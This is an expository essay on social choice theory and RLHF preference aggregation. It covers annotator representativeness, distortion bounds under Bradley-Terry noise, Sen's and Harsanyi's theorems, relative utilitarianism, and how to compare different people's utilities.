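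Whether such control is objectionable depends on the annotators' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne 2026) distinguishes three. Annotators may extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider, in which case the designers are free to overrule them. They may provide evidence, for example about whether an answer is true, in which case expertise can justify giving some people more weight. Or they may have authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how the model should behave, and anonymity is most important in this role. Asking annotators which answer best fits company policy suggests the first role, while asking whether the system should be able to produce an answer suggests the third.

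Coyne argues that to have such authority, annotators must be a random or representative sample of the population, and developers probably have to agree to be bound by their decisions. Anonymity requires neither condition and guarantees equal treatment only among the people a company recruits. Rawat (2026) notes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* that a model trained on pooled labels from an unrepresentative group of contractors does not optimise society's preferences.

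Treating annotators equally can result in treating the public unequally. Suppose a population consists of two groups of equal size. In the first, 30% of people prefer response y to the alternative, and in the second 90% do, so 60% of the population prefers y. If a company recruits 80 people from the first group and 20 from the second, probably only about 42% of its annotators will prefer y. Giving each annotator from the second group four times the weight brings the share back to 60%, but violates anonymity among annotators. This correction works only if the company knows which groups matter and recruits people who are typical of them, and it can't represent a group from which the company recruited nobody.

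## Ordinal inputs: what pairwise choices reveal about strength of preference

Arrow's framework takes only ordinal data, and the standard RLHF label, a choice between two responses, is ordinal too. An annotator who picks Y over Z produces the same label whether the difference matters to them a great deal or hardly at all. But a large set of labels can contain information about strength of preference, because people choose more consistently when the difference between two responses is large. Inconsistent choices are therefore evidence of a weak preference.

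### How noisy choices reveal strength

Under the Bradley-Terry model with a choice sharpness β of 1, someone who prefers Y to Z by 1 unit of utility picks Y 73% of the time, rising to 98% if the gap is 4 units. A developer who could ask the same person the same question repeatedly, and get a fresh answer each time, could infer the size of the gap from the frequencies. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) point out in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that with enough such answers, the developer would learn the person's utilities, apart from an arbitrary constant.

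Noise can help reveal strength of preference even if each person answers only once. Suppose 51% of people prefer one response by 0.01, on a utility scale from 0 to 1, and 49% prefer the other by 1. If everyone always chose the response they preferred, the first would win 51% of comparisons. With a β of 5, the 51% choose almost at random while the 49% nearly always pick their favourite, so the second response wins about 74%. The same applies to full rankings. In *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026), voters build their rankings by weighted random draws, as in Liu and colleagues' model. An option with utility u has weight e^(βu), so options with higher utility tend to come earlier.

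Arrow's theorem excludes information about strength of preference because it assumes that each person's ranking is fixed and free of error. In RLHF, a single choice between two responses gives only ordinal information, but a whole dataset of choices can also reveal strength of preference.

### What pooling loses

Developers rarely ask anyone the same question twice. They pool answers from many people, which loses much of the information about strength of preference that they could have gotten from the noise in each person's answers. The table describes two populations that choose between Y and Z with a β of 1.

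| Population | Share of people | Utility of Y minus utility of Z | Chance of choosing Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 0 | 50% |
| Second | 25% | 4 | 98.2% |
| Second | 75% | −0.67 | 33.9% |

In the second population, Y wins 0.25 × 98.2% + 0.75 × 33.9% = 50% of comparisons, the same as in the first. Yet people in the second population gain an average of 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 × 0.67 = 0.5 units from Y. Asking more people wouldn't distinguish the populations, because both produce the same win rate.

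Swapping the names Y and Z gives a third population with the same win rate, in which Z is better by 0.5 units. The option that is worse on average can even win most comparisons. If the majority in the second population preferred Z by 0.8 units, Z would win 52% of comparisons although Y would still be 0.4 units better on average.

This happens because the logistic curve flattens as preferences get stronger. The first 0.67 units of preference raise a person's chance of choosing their favourite by 16 percentage points, but the next 3.33 units add only 32. Halpern and colleagues explain that the same ambiguity arises whenever the relationship between utility and choice isn't linear. If it were, the pooled win rate would measure the average difference in utility directly.

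Standard RLHF can't be relied on to maximise average utility. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) argue this by contradiction in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. If training always found the best model for average utility, we could calculate the average utilities from that model's probabilities. But no method can learn average utilities from anonymous comparisons.

An even split doesn't necessarily show that people disagree. As *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) points out, it may reflect lasting differences between people, indifference that a forced choice conceals, or both. An "about the same" button would distinguish lasting differences from indifference, provided that indifferent people used it.

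### How much average utility a method can lose

A developer can still look for a response whose average utility is close to the best. Distortion is a worst-case ratio that measures how far a method can fall short. A method with a distortion of 2 always delivers at least half of the best achievable average utility.

Gölz and colleagues studied populations in which people have their own utilities, between 0 and 1, and choose according to the Bradley-Terry model with the same β. They proved that if each person makes one comparison and the list of responses is long, no method can guarantee a distortion below

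(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

even with an unlimited number of people. At a β of 5, this is about 2.5.

The proof relies on a case with one good response among many worse ones. Suppose β is 5, and 9.2% of people give response A a utility of 1 and every other response 0. The remaining 90.8% give A a utility of 0 and every other response 0.04. The minority chooses A over another response 99.3% of the time and the majority 45% of the time, so A wins half its comparisons. Everyone is indifferent between the other responses, so those pairs split evenly too. No method can identify A from these data except by luck, even though A's average utility is 0.092 and every other response's is 0.036.

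The bound is the ratio of two slopes. When a person is nearly indifferent between two responses, their chance of choosing one rises at a rate of β/4 per unit of utility. Averaged over utility differences from 0 to 1, the rate is σ(β) − ½. With a β of 5, these rates are 1.25 and 0.49, so the weakest preferences affect the win rate about 2.5 times as much per unit of utility as the strongest ones.

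Nash learning, which trains a model towards a maximal lottery, achieves this bound exactly. At equilibrium, its responses win at least half their comparisons on average against any alternative, including the response with the highest average utility. Gölz and colleagues show that the amount by which one response's win rate against another exceeds one half is at most

(β/4) · (its average utility) − (σ(β) − ½) · (the other's average utility)

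For Nash learning, this expression can't be negative, so the best response's average utility is at most Nash learning's average utility times the ratio of the two slopes.

The Borda count, which RLHF follows when nothing limits how far it moves from the starting model, has a weaker guarantee. The table gives approximate values calculated from the formulas of Gölz and colleagues.

| β | Chance of choosing a response with utility 1 over one with utility 0 | Lowest possible distortion (Nash learning) | Borda count, at least | Borda count, at most |
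|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 3.48 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 8.03 | 25.0 |

For large β, the Borda count's distortion is at least about β and at most on the order of β². Gölz and colleagues suggest that people might choose their least favourite response over their favourite 1% of the time. That rate implies a β of about 4.6, at which Nash learning has a distortion of about 2.34 and so would achieve at least about 43% of the best possible average utility.

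The guarantees get worse as β rises because people who choose more consistently reveal less about the strength of their preferences. Classical research on distortion assumes that voters make no errors, so their choices look the same whether they strongly prefer one option or are breaking a tie between two they like equally. Under this assumption, the distortion of any rule that doesn't use randomness grows at least as fast as the square of the number of options, and the Borda count's distortion is infinite. Randomized rules can do better, but their distortion still grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of options, even if everyone's utilities have the same total or range. By contrast, the Bradley-Terry bounds for Nash learning and the Borda count don't depend on the number of options.

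### When a drift penalty makes RLHF worse

RLHF's guarantee can be much worse when a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. Suppose β is 5 and people have these utilities:

| Group | Share of people | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 97% | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Minority | 3% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

C is the best response, with an average utility of 0.97, compared with 0.19 for A and 0.03 for B. But because of the minority, B beats C slightly more often than A does, in 3.6% of comparisons rather than 3.2%. If C appears in the comparison data 150 times as often as A or B, the rewards for A and B depend mostly on how often each beats C. B therefore gets a higher reward than A, although people prefer A to B 71% of the time.

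This matters when the starting model almost never writes C, because a limit on drift then keeps C rare and the trained model must mostly write A or B. RLHF trains it to write B, which delivers less than a sixth of A's average utility. Gölz and colleagues proved that in examples of this kind the loss can grow exponentially with β. If developers choose the two responses in each pair together instead of drawing them independently, the distortion can be unbounded even at a fixed β. Nash learning keeps its original guarantee in both cases, measured against the best model within the same distance of the starting model.

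The exponential loss arises only when the comparison data and the starting model are mismatched. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) analysed RLHF with reward clipping, which caps the size of the rewards. If the responses in the comparisons follow the same distribution as the starting model's output, the distortion is on the order of β, the best possible up to a constant factor. Otherwise, in a representative case, it grows roughly with β times the logarithm of the largest mismatch, so a response that is 1,000 times as common in the comparisons as in the starting model's output contributes a factor of only about 7. Developers can reduce the mismatch by drawing the responses for comparison from the model they are about to train.

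### Worst cases and typical data

Distortion doesn't measure how often the worst case occurs. In the proof with one hidden response, the sizes of the groups and the strengths of their preferences must balance almost exactly, and none of the bounds depends on evidence that real annotators resemble such a population. A method with higher distortion could still do better on typical data. The lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that diverse preferences alone don't usually make RLHF break down, but this is also a theoretical result about guarantees, not a measurement of users' utility.

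A large ratio may also correspond to a small loss. In the hidden-response example, the average person loses less than 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding 1 to every utility would leave everybody's choices unchanged but reduce the ratio from 2.5 to 1.05. The bounds therefore depend on a meaningful zero point, which pairwise choices can't reveal.

They also assume that choices follow utility. Dai and Fleisig give the example of someone who prefers both longer answers and answers that avoid gender stereotypes, but cares more that the model learns to avoid stereotypes. If length influences this person's labels too much, the consistency of those labels will partly measure a bias toward length. Dai and Fleisig suggest adapting distortion to cover the gap between what people choose and what they value.

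### Linking answers to people

Preference datasets typically don't record which answers came from the same annotator. Keeping that link can reveal information that is lost when answers are pooled. In the hidden-response example, suppose each person compares A with two other responses and makes independent errors. A wins both comparisons 27.5% of the time, whereas an ordinary response would win both of its comparisons 25% of the time. The difference shows that A divides opinion.

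These two answers don't show whether the minority loves or hates A. If 9.2% of people gave A a utility of 0 and every other response 1, while the others gave A 0.04 and every other response 0, A would again win both comparisons 27.5% of the time, but it would be the worst response on the list. A third question would distinguish the two cases, because A would win all three comparisons 17.3% of the time if the minority loves it and 15.1% if the minority hates it.

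Linked answers help only if the training method uses the links. Gölz and colleagues extended their lower bound to any number of comparisons per person, for methods that, given m responses, have at most a 1/m probability of choosing one that loses to every other response by majority. The Borda count and maximal lotteries both qualify. Both fail if the example is changed so that A loses each of its comparisons by a tiny margin.

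Linking several comparisons to the same person matters even more when a developer cares about how evenly a response spreads its benefits. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the population 3 and the other half 1. Both average 2, but an egalitarian would choose the first. One egalitarian objective multiplies people's utilities instead of adding them, which for two people gives 4 for the first response and 3 for the second. A developer can't pursue this kind of objective with only one comparison per person, because universal indifference looks the same as an even split between people with strong opposing preferences.

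### Two comparisons per person

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, worked out what one or two answers per person can reveal under stronger assumptions. Utilities must follow the linear social choice model, with features the developer already knows. The squares of each person's weights must add up to 1. For any mix of features, the developer must be able to find two responses that differ in exactly those proportions. In the main analysis, people must also answer without error.

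Under these conditions, one comparison per person is enough to find the response with the highest average utility. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because people now reveal strength through the trade-offs they accept. Someone with a weight of 0.6 on humour and 0.8 on detail will give up 3 units of detail for anything more than 4 units of humour. The developer sees only one answer from each person, but can see how the share of people who accept a trade changes with its terms. Write q for the difference between two responses' features, scaled to length 1, and Q(q) for the share of people who prefer the response with more of that mix. The average weights are then

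(1/c) · E[Q(q) · q]

where the average E runs over every direction q, and c depends only on the number of features. The formula works because the directions one person would accept lie symmetrically around that person's own weights. Their average therefore points the same way as the weights, and equal lengths ensure that everyone counts equally in the total.

One comparison per user still can't reveal how widely opinions are spread. Suppose half of one population likes humour and the other half dislikes it equally, and nobody cares about detail. In a second population, people divide over detail in the same way and nobody cares about humour. Every comparison splits evenly in both populations, so a developer can't tell whether users disagree about humour or detail.

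Asking each person to make two comparisons distinguishes the two populations. In the first comparison, one response is both funnier and more detailed than the other, and in the second, the funnier response is less detailed. People in the first population choose the funnier response both times or neither time, while people in the second choose it exactly once. Ge and colleagues proved that two comparisons per person, over enough different pairs, identify the entire distribution of weights. The result extends to noisy choices such as those of the Bradley-Terry model. Halpern and colleagues report that Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis also found a single comparison per person insufficient for egalitarian objectives under Bradley-Terry choices. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* cites their work as a reason to collect richer feedback.

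One answer per person can also identify the whole distribution if each person is asked whether they strongly prefer one response, meaning that its utility exceeds the other's by more than a threshold. Almost any threshold between 0 and 1 works, but everyone has to use the same one. The developer also has to control how far apart the two responses are and the mix of features in which they differ. Ge and colleagues note that many preference datasets already record whether a preference is strong or weak.

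### Best-of-three questions

Another option is to ask people for their favourite of three responses. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) assume that people's utilities for a list of responses follow a joint normal distribution, with an average for each response and a correlation for each pair. They prove that pairwise choices can't identify the correlations. For example, if every response has the same average utility, every comparison splits evenly whatever the correlations are.

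Suppose three responses, A, B and C, have equal averages and equal spreads. Opinions of A and B have a correlation of 0.9, while opinions of C are unrelated to either. C is then the favourite of 45% of people, and A and B of 27.5% each. If opinions of A and B were also uncorrelated, each response would be the favourite of a third. This kind of vote-splitting caused errors in the reward models that assumed Luce's condition, but here it provides the missing information.

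Pairwise and best-of-three choices together determine the share of people who hold each possible ranking of three responses. For instance, the share who rank them ABC is the share who prefer B to C minus the share who choose B as the best of the three. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved that these shares identify all the averages and correlations, even for longer lists. This requires no links between answers. The researchers also report better predictions of individual preferences on several real datasets.

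The result requires the model to set each person's average utility over the list to zero, since adding a constant to all of one person's utilities doesn't change that person's choices. The model must also fix the overall spread of utilities in the population and rule out exact relationships between responses beyond the one that the zero average creates. Multiplying all of one person's utilities by ten would leave their favourite in every set of three unchanged, so the assumed normal distribution determines how large that person's utilities are relative to other people's. For Ge and colleagues, equal-length weights determine this relative size.

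## Why scores alone do not lift the impossibility: comparing persons

Ge and colleagues and Cherapanamjeri and colleagues both had to assume how large one person's utilities are relative to another's, because people's choices don't reveal it. Asking annotators for scores doesn't remove the need for that assumption. Scores show how strongly each person prefers one response to another, but only on that person's own scale. It is a common mistake to think that adding up scores escapes Arrow's theorem because the theorem is about rankings. If nothing makes different people's scales comparable, the impossibility remains.

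### Separate scales

Suppose annotator 1 gives response A 6 points and B 3, while annotator 2 gives A 2 points and B 7. B has the higher total, 10 to 8. If annotator 1 had used a scale ten times as long and given 60 and 30, A would win 62 to 37, even though annotator 1's opinions would be the same and only the unit used to express them would differ.

Sen proved in 1970 that no rule avoids this problem. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (Baccelli, 2022) sets his result beside Arrow's. In Sen's version, the rule takes everyone's utilities as input. He kept Arrow's conditions of unrestricted domain, social ordering, unanimity and no dictator, and restated IIA so that the collective ranking of two options depends only on the utilities people get from those two. He also required the collective ranking to stay the same when each person i's utility uᵢ becomes aᵢuᵢ + bᵢ, where aᵢ is positive and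 both numbers can differ from person to person. With three or more options, no rule meets all these conditions.

The proof shows that Sen's conditions imply Arrow's. Take two sets of utilities, u and v, in which each person ranks A and B the same way. Annotator 1 might give them 6 and 3 in u, and 100 and 99 in v. Dividing annotator 1's utilities in u by 3 and adding 98 turns 6 and 3 into 100 and 99. A similar adjustment works for everyone else, because stretching and shifting can turn any two numbers into any other two in the same order. These adjustments can't affect the collective ranking. The adjusted utilities match v on A and B, so under IIA for utilities, u and v must give the same collective ranking of A and B. That ranking therefore depends only on how each person ranks the two, which is Arrow's original IIA, so his theorem applies.

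Sen wrote that "cardinality alone seems to kill no dragons" (quoted by Baccelli). Cardinal scores add information about the relative sizes of one person's preferences, for example that the gap between A and B is three times the gap between B and C. D'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, point out that comparing two gaps takes at least three measurements, while IIA for utilities allows only two per person.

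Looking at three responses at a time doesn't help if there are more than three in all. Suppose the collective ranking of any three responses depends only on everyone's scores for those three. Let u and v be two sets of scores that agree on A and B but may differ on the others. A third set can match u on A, B and C, and v on A, B and D. It must produce the same ranking of A and B as both u and v. So u and v produce the same ranking of A and B, which means that ranking still depends only on the scores for those two.

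### What each kind of comparison allows

A designer who keeps IIA for utilities therefore needs some interpersonal comparability, the ability to compare either how much different people gain or how well off they are. D'Aspremont and Gevers worked out which rules different kinds of comparison allow, and *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (Roberts, 2006) reviews the results. The table describes each kind by the changes to people's utilities that do not affect the available information.

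| Information | Changes that make no difference | Comparisons between people | Rules that treat everyone alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, no comparison | φᵢ(uᵢ), with a separate increasing function φᵢ for each person | None | None |
| Cardinal, no comparison | aᵢuᵢ + bᵢ, with separate aᵢ > 0 and bᵢ for each person | None | None |
| Comparable differences | a·uᵢ + bᵢ, with the same a > 0 for everyone | Who gains more | Utilitarian sum |
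| Comparable levels | φ(uᵢ), with the same increasing φ for everyone | Who is better off | Priority to the worst off |
| Full comparability | a·uᵢ + b, with the same a > 0 and b for everyone | Who gains more and who is better off | Both of these, and rules that combine average utility with a measure of inequality |

The last column assumes unrestricted domain, social ordering, IIA for utilities, anonymity and a strong form of unanimity, under which an option ranks higher if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody. Singling out priority to the worst off also requires that people who are indifferent between all the options don't affect the result, and that the rule doesn't always favour the best off.

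Suppose response A gives two people utilities of 5 and 5, and response B gives them 8 and 1. A has the higher total, and its worst-off person is better off. Squaring all four numbers gives B the higher total, 65 to 50, but the worst-off person is still better off under A. If we instead add 10 to the second person's original utilities, A still has the higher total, 20 to 19, but the lowest utility is now 5 under A and 8 under B. Utilitarian sums therefore require utility differences to be comparable across people, while priority to the worst off requires utility levels to be comparable.

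Comparing only users' utility levels leads to an extreme rule. The rule favours a response that raises the worst-off user's utility from 1 to 1.1 and lowers everyone else's from 10 to 2, however many other users there are. It can't weigh the small gain against the large losses, because applying the same increasing function to everyone's utility could make the gain large and the losses small without changing how the levels compare.

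Even with full comparability, a rule can't become more averse to inequality as inequality grows, since that would require a fixed zero as well. In Roberts's example, a rule treats utilities of 10 and 10 as equal in value to 8 and 14. Stretching everyone's scale around 10 shows that the rule must also treat 10 and 10 as equal to 9 and 12, and to 6 and 18.

Adding up utilities also requires more than knowing who gains most. Suppose annotator 1 gains more from a change than annotator 2 loses, and annotator 2 loses more than annotator 3. Annotator 1's gain might be larger or smaller than the two losses together. Roberts proved that if a rule uses only the order of people's gains and losses between the two options being compared, it can add up two people's utilities but must ignore everyone else. But if another option would lower annotator 2's utility further, by exactly as much as annotator 3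 loses, then annotator 2's total loss under that option equals the two original losses together, and the designer can compare it with annotator 1's gain. The utilitarian rule therefore relies on other options to establish a common unit, even though it satisfies IIA for utilities once that unit exists.

### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi used how people choose under risk to argue for adding up utilities. His theorem has three premises.

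Its first premise is that each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. Preferences must be complete and transitive, and must not jump when probabilities change slightly. A person who prefers one lottery to another must still prefer it when both are mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion. We can then assign utilities to outcomes so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. If someone is indifferent between getting B for certain and a lottery with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C, B's utility lies 70% of the way from C's to A's. Each person's zero and unit remain arbitrary, so these utilities are cardinal but do not by themselves allow comparisons between people.

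Harsanyi also assumes that the collective's preferences over lotteries obey the same axioms. His remaining premise is a form of unanimity: if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the collective. It follows that the collective's utility is

U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x) + constant

and if the collective also follows strict unanimous preferences, the weights wᵢ can all be zero or positive.

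A case with two people shows why. An outcome can benefit both of them, only the first, only the second, or neither, and each person has a utility of 1 if they benefit and 0 otherwise. A coin toss between "only the first" and "only the second" gives each person an expected utility of 0.5. So does a coin toss between "both" and "neither". Both people are indifferent between the two tosses, so the collective must be too. If its utility for "neither" is 0, its utility for "both" must equal the sum of its utilities for "only the first" and "only the second", which are the weights w₁ and w₂.

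An egalitarian might reject the premises, because one toss always leaves somebody behind and the other never does. The theorem is more robust in other respects. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that when unanimity nearly holds, the collective's utility is still close to a weighted sum. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, allow people to be undecided by giving each person a set of utility functions, all of which must agree before that person prefers an option. They require that if nobody considers one lottery at least as good as another, the collective doesn't either. For every way of picking one function from each person's set, the collective's set must then contain a weighted sum of those functions.

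None of these results determines the weights. Multiplying annotator 1's utilities by ten and dividing w₁ by ten leaves the collective's preferences unchanged, so Harsanyi's theorem is compatible with any exchange rate between people's utilities. The theorem doesn't contradict Sen's result, because it considers one fixed set of preferences and the weights may differ for another. If a single rule has to cover all possible preferences, satisfy IIA for utilities and ignore each person's choice of unit, it must put all the weight on one person.

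### Relative utilitarianism

Relative utilitarianism offers one way to set the weights. It rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 for their worst option to 1 for their best, then adds them up. Suppose the two annotators from the first example both give 0 to a third response, C. Annotator 1's scores of 6, 3 and 0 for A, B and C become 1, 0.5 and 0, and annotator 2's scores of 2, 7 and 0 become 0.29, 1 and 0. B wins with 1.5 to A's 1.29, and multiplying annotator 1's original scores by ten would not change these totals.

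This method violates IIA for utilities. If annotator 2 came to detest C and gave it −43, annotator 2's rescaled scores for A and B would be 0.9 and 1. A would then win by 1.9 to 1.5, although nobody had changed their scores for A or B. A single strong aversion reduces a person's influence over how the other options are ranked. Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Welfarist Control Design*, give a similar example and object that the method exposes the ranking to manipulation.

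Peitler and Schlag defend the method with a weaker independence condition. It requires the collective to ignore people's opinions of an unavailable option only when everyone ranks that option between their best and worst of the others. Such an option can't change either end of anyone's scale. Under this condition, C can affect the ranking of A and B because it is at the bottom of both annotators' scales.

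Peitler and Schlag combine this condition with anonymity, strong unanimity, the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms for the collective, and Arrow's assumption of menu independence. They prove that relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies all five if n people have at least 2n + 4 possible options. Dhillon and Mertens derived the same rule in 1999 from weaker but more technical conditions.

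The proof uses Harsanyi's theorem, which makes the collective's utility a weighted sum of individual utilities. Suppose each person has an option they like best and everyone else likes least. Swapping the names of two people has the same effect as swapping the names of their two options, so the collective must be indifferent between these options. On the 0–1 scale, each option is worth 1 to one person and 0 to everybody else, so its collective utility equals that person's weight, and the weights must be equal. The proof then uses the independence conditions to extend the result to cases without such options.

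If we instead keep IIA and weaken menu independence, we get a version in which the range covers only the options on offer. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) derives a relative utilitarian solution for bargaining, where people must agree on an outcome. It relies on a weaker version of John Nash's bargaining condition. Nash's condition is also called IIA, but it concerns how the chosen outcome changes when the set of feasible outcomes shrinks.

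The choice of scale can decide a policy. In an example from Peitler and Schlag, a monopolist charges students $20 and adults $35, or charges everyone $30 if the law forbids different prices. The single price costs students $7,500 in total and benefits adults by $18,750, so it is the better policy if utility is measured in dollars. On the 0–1 scale, each student's utility falls from 0.25 to 0.06 and each adult's rises from 0.25 to 0.33. With equal numbers of students and adults, separate prices give the higher total on this scale.

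Baccelli argues that relaxing IIA is itself a way of allowing comparisons between people. Relative utilitarianism fits this description, because it treats the move from worst to best outcome as equally valuable for everyone. This assumption is hard to accept when people have very different amounts at stake. A user who finds all the responses almost equally good gets as much influence as one whose health depends on the answer. In the earlier kindergarten example, relative utilitarianism gives the sensible answer only because each child's own death is among the possible outcomes.

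Hall and colleagues describe another way to weaken IIA for utilities, by letting the ranking depend on one fixed benchmark that is worse for everyone than any available option. The Nash product ranks options by multiplying people's gains over the benchmark. In the original example with C as the benchmark, A scores 6 × 2 = 12 and B scores 3 × 7 = 21. If annotator 1's scores are ten times as large, both products are too, so B still wins. The rule therefore needs no common unit, but somebody has to choose the benchmark.

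### Utilities with a shared unit

Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, ask when people's preferences themselves provide a common unit. Money does so if each person's utility is an amount of money plus a term for everything else, because an extra t dollars then raises anyone's utility by t. Their definition extends this idea to other changes. For each amount t, let φₜ be a change that turns any option x into another option, φₜ(x). A change of zero has no effect, and a change of s followed by one of t is the same as a change of s + t. People's utilities are comparable if a single family of changes satisfies

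uᵢ(φₜ(x)) = uᵢ(x) + t

for every person i, every option x and every feasible t. Given such a unit, a person's preferences determine their utilities up to an added constant.

Caradonna and Raines then consider a planner who uses only utility differences measured in the common unit and otherwise follows Arrow by satisfying IIA for utilities, strong unanimity and anonymity. They prove that this planner must rank options by the sum of people's utilities. D'Aspremont and Gevers earlier reached the same conclusion by assuming differences are comparable. The new theorem covers only utilities that share a unit, and that unit gives the planner a reason to compare them.

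Using a common unit means giving up unrestricted domain, because the unit has to be something everyone wants more of, and some populations have no such thing. One example is the three annotators whose opinions of humour and detail formed a Condorcet cycle. Their weights on humour were 2, −1 and −1, and their weights on detail were 1, 1 and −2. Both sets add up to zero, so no change in humour and detail can benefit all three.

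Suppose responses also vary in accuracy and politeness, and all three annotators value both. Their weights are 1, 2 and 4 on accuracy, and 4, 2 and 1 on politeness. We can make one point of accuracy the unit by dividing each annotator's utilities by their weight on accuracy. We could instead use a point of politeness, or half a point of each combined. The table gives the total utility of the original three responses, assuming that they are equally accurate and equally polite.

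| Unit | A | B | C | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One point of accuracy | 1.25 | 1 | 0 | A |
| One point of politeness | −1 | −1.25 | 0 | C |
| Half a point of each | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | B |

All three units meet the definition, but a different response is best under each. Caradonna and Raines accept that choosing among several available units requires further economic or normative considerations.

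They use the same idea to explain why the main rules for preferences over lotteries disagree. If the unit moves a fixed amount of probability from worse outcomes to better ones, the planner maximises a weighted sum of expected utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem. The weights depend on which outcomes gain or lose probability, which is why Harsanyi's premises couldn't determine them. Moving probability from the worst outcome to the best gives relative utilitarianism. Raising the probability of every outcome except the worst by the same percentage gives the Nash product. If people's preferences are varied enough, only these units and combinations of them are possible.

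The outcomes in this analysis are sums of money, so everyone agrees on which is best and which is worst. Chatbot users often disagree about that, but Peitler and Schlag's version of relative utilitarianism still applies because it lets each person have their own best and worst outcome.

### Comparisons as value judgments

Economists have long objected to comparing utilities between people. Lionel Robbins called such comparisons meaningless in 1935, and *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) quotes Arrow as saying in 1951 that they have "no meaning". Arrow later said he would like to be a utilitarian but didn't know where the utilities came from, and asked, "What are those objects we are adding up?" A milder objection is that people can make these comparisons, but only by relying on values that the data don't contain.

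Caradonna and Raines, who quote this remark, answer that the utilities are amounts of a shared unit. Whether a proposed set of utilities has such a unit is a factual question, and some sets do not. In one of their examples, a planner chooses which of two goods to make more expensive for three households. The planner measures each household's utility by the money it would need, at fixed reference prices, to be as satisfied as it would be under each option. The sum of these amounts favours raising the price of the second good. But these utilities have no common unit, and a sum of utilities that do have one favours raising the price of the first.

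This answers the charge that adding up utilities is meaningless, but it doesn't remove the value judgment. Caradonna and Raines do not claim that equal numbers represent equal well-being. With accuracy as the unit, annotator 3's original utilities count a quarter as much as annotator 1's because annotator 3 cares four times as much about accuracy. Measuring utility in dollars similarly favours the rich, who will usually pay more for the same benefit. Treating a point of accuracy as equally valuable to everyone is therefore a moral choice, and so is using accuracy instead of politeness as the unit.

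Asking people how to compare utilities would create another problem of collective choice. *Objective Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1995) considers how to merge conflicting views about these comparisons into one. Under mild conditions, any method of merging them must adopt one person's view if the comparisons cover only levels and differences. Other methods become possible if people can also compare ratios, for example by judging that one person is twice as well off as another.

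A developer can also leave the exchange rate partly open. Sen observed that we can accept that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost without knowing exactly how to compare people. Suppose a developer believes that a point on annotator 2's scale is worth between half a point and two points on annotator 1's. A gain of 5 points for annotator 1 then outweighs a loss of 2 for annotator 2, which is worth at most 4 points on annotator 1's scale. A loss of 3 could be worth anywhere from 1.5 to 6, so the developer would leave those two responses unranked. Roberts suggests assigning probabilities to the possible exchange rates and comparing expected totals. This produces a complete ranking, but the ranking depends on how well the developer can estimate those probabilities.

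## Measuring how strongly one person prefers

Any rule that weighs one person's gains against another's requires a measure of how much each person gains. Measuring this is hard even for a single person, and a developer with only one user would still have to do it.

### Trade-offs between prompts

Training often improves a model's answers to some prompts at the expense of its answers to others. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, proved that no method using only ordinal labels can always find the best available model.

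Suppose two models differ on only two prompts. The first gives the better answer to a medical question, and the second writes the better poem. One user cares more about the medical answer and prefers the first model, while another cares more about the poem and prefers the second. If both users compared the responses prompt by prompt, they would give the same labels. A training method would receive the same data from either user and choose the same model, which would be wrong for one of them. Extra labels wouldn't help, because the two users would agree on those too.

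The problem disappears if some available model gives the best response to every prompt, but training rarely achieves that. Whitfill and Slocum trained a language model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from people's choices without a separate reward model, and tracked the loss on 100 validation examples. The average loss fell, but for 27% of the examples it ended higher than it started.

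The proof assumes that people choose without error, although noisy choices can reveal strength of preference. Whitfill and Slocum reply that preference datasets usually contain only one comparison of each pair, and that choice frequencies can be a poor guide to importance. For example, almost everyone prefers correct spelling to an obvious spelling mistake and sound medical advice to dangerous advice, so a Bradley-Terry model would treat the two improvements as about equally important.

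Whitfill and Slocum also work out what information is missing. If a person's preferences between models satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, each response has a score r(x, y), and the person prefers the model with the higher expected score, added up over prompts. The only changes to the scores that preserve these preferences have the form

a · r(x, y) + b(x), with a > 0

To settle trade-offs, a measure of strength must use the same unit a on every prompt, though the zero point b can differ. This is the "comparable differences" assumption of social choice theory, with prompts in place of people.

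Whitfill and Slocum note that they model a single preference, the developer's, and don't try to aggregate preferences across people, so their theorem is not a version of Arrow's. It shows that ordinal labels are inadequate even without disagreement, but not that cardinal labels would resolve a disagreement.

### Willingness to pay

Whitfill and Slocum's solution is to ask annotators for the most they would happily pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. This puts all prompts on one scale if an extra dollar is always worth the same to the annotator, so that one $5 improvement is worth five $1 improvements. Training then looks for scores that minimise

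Σ (r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) − w)²

where w is the amount the annotator stated for that pair.

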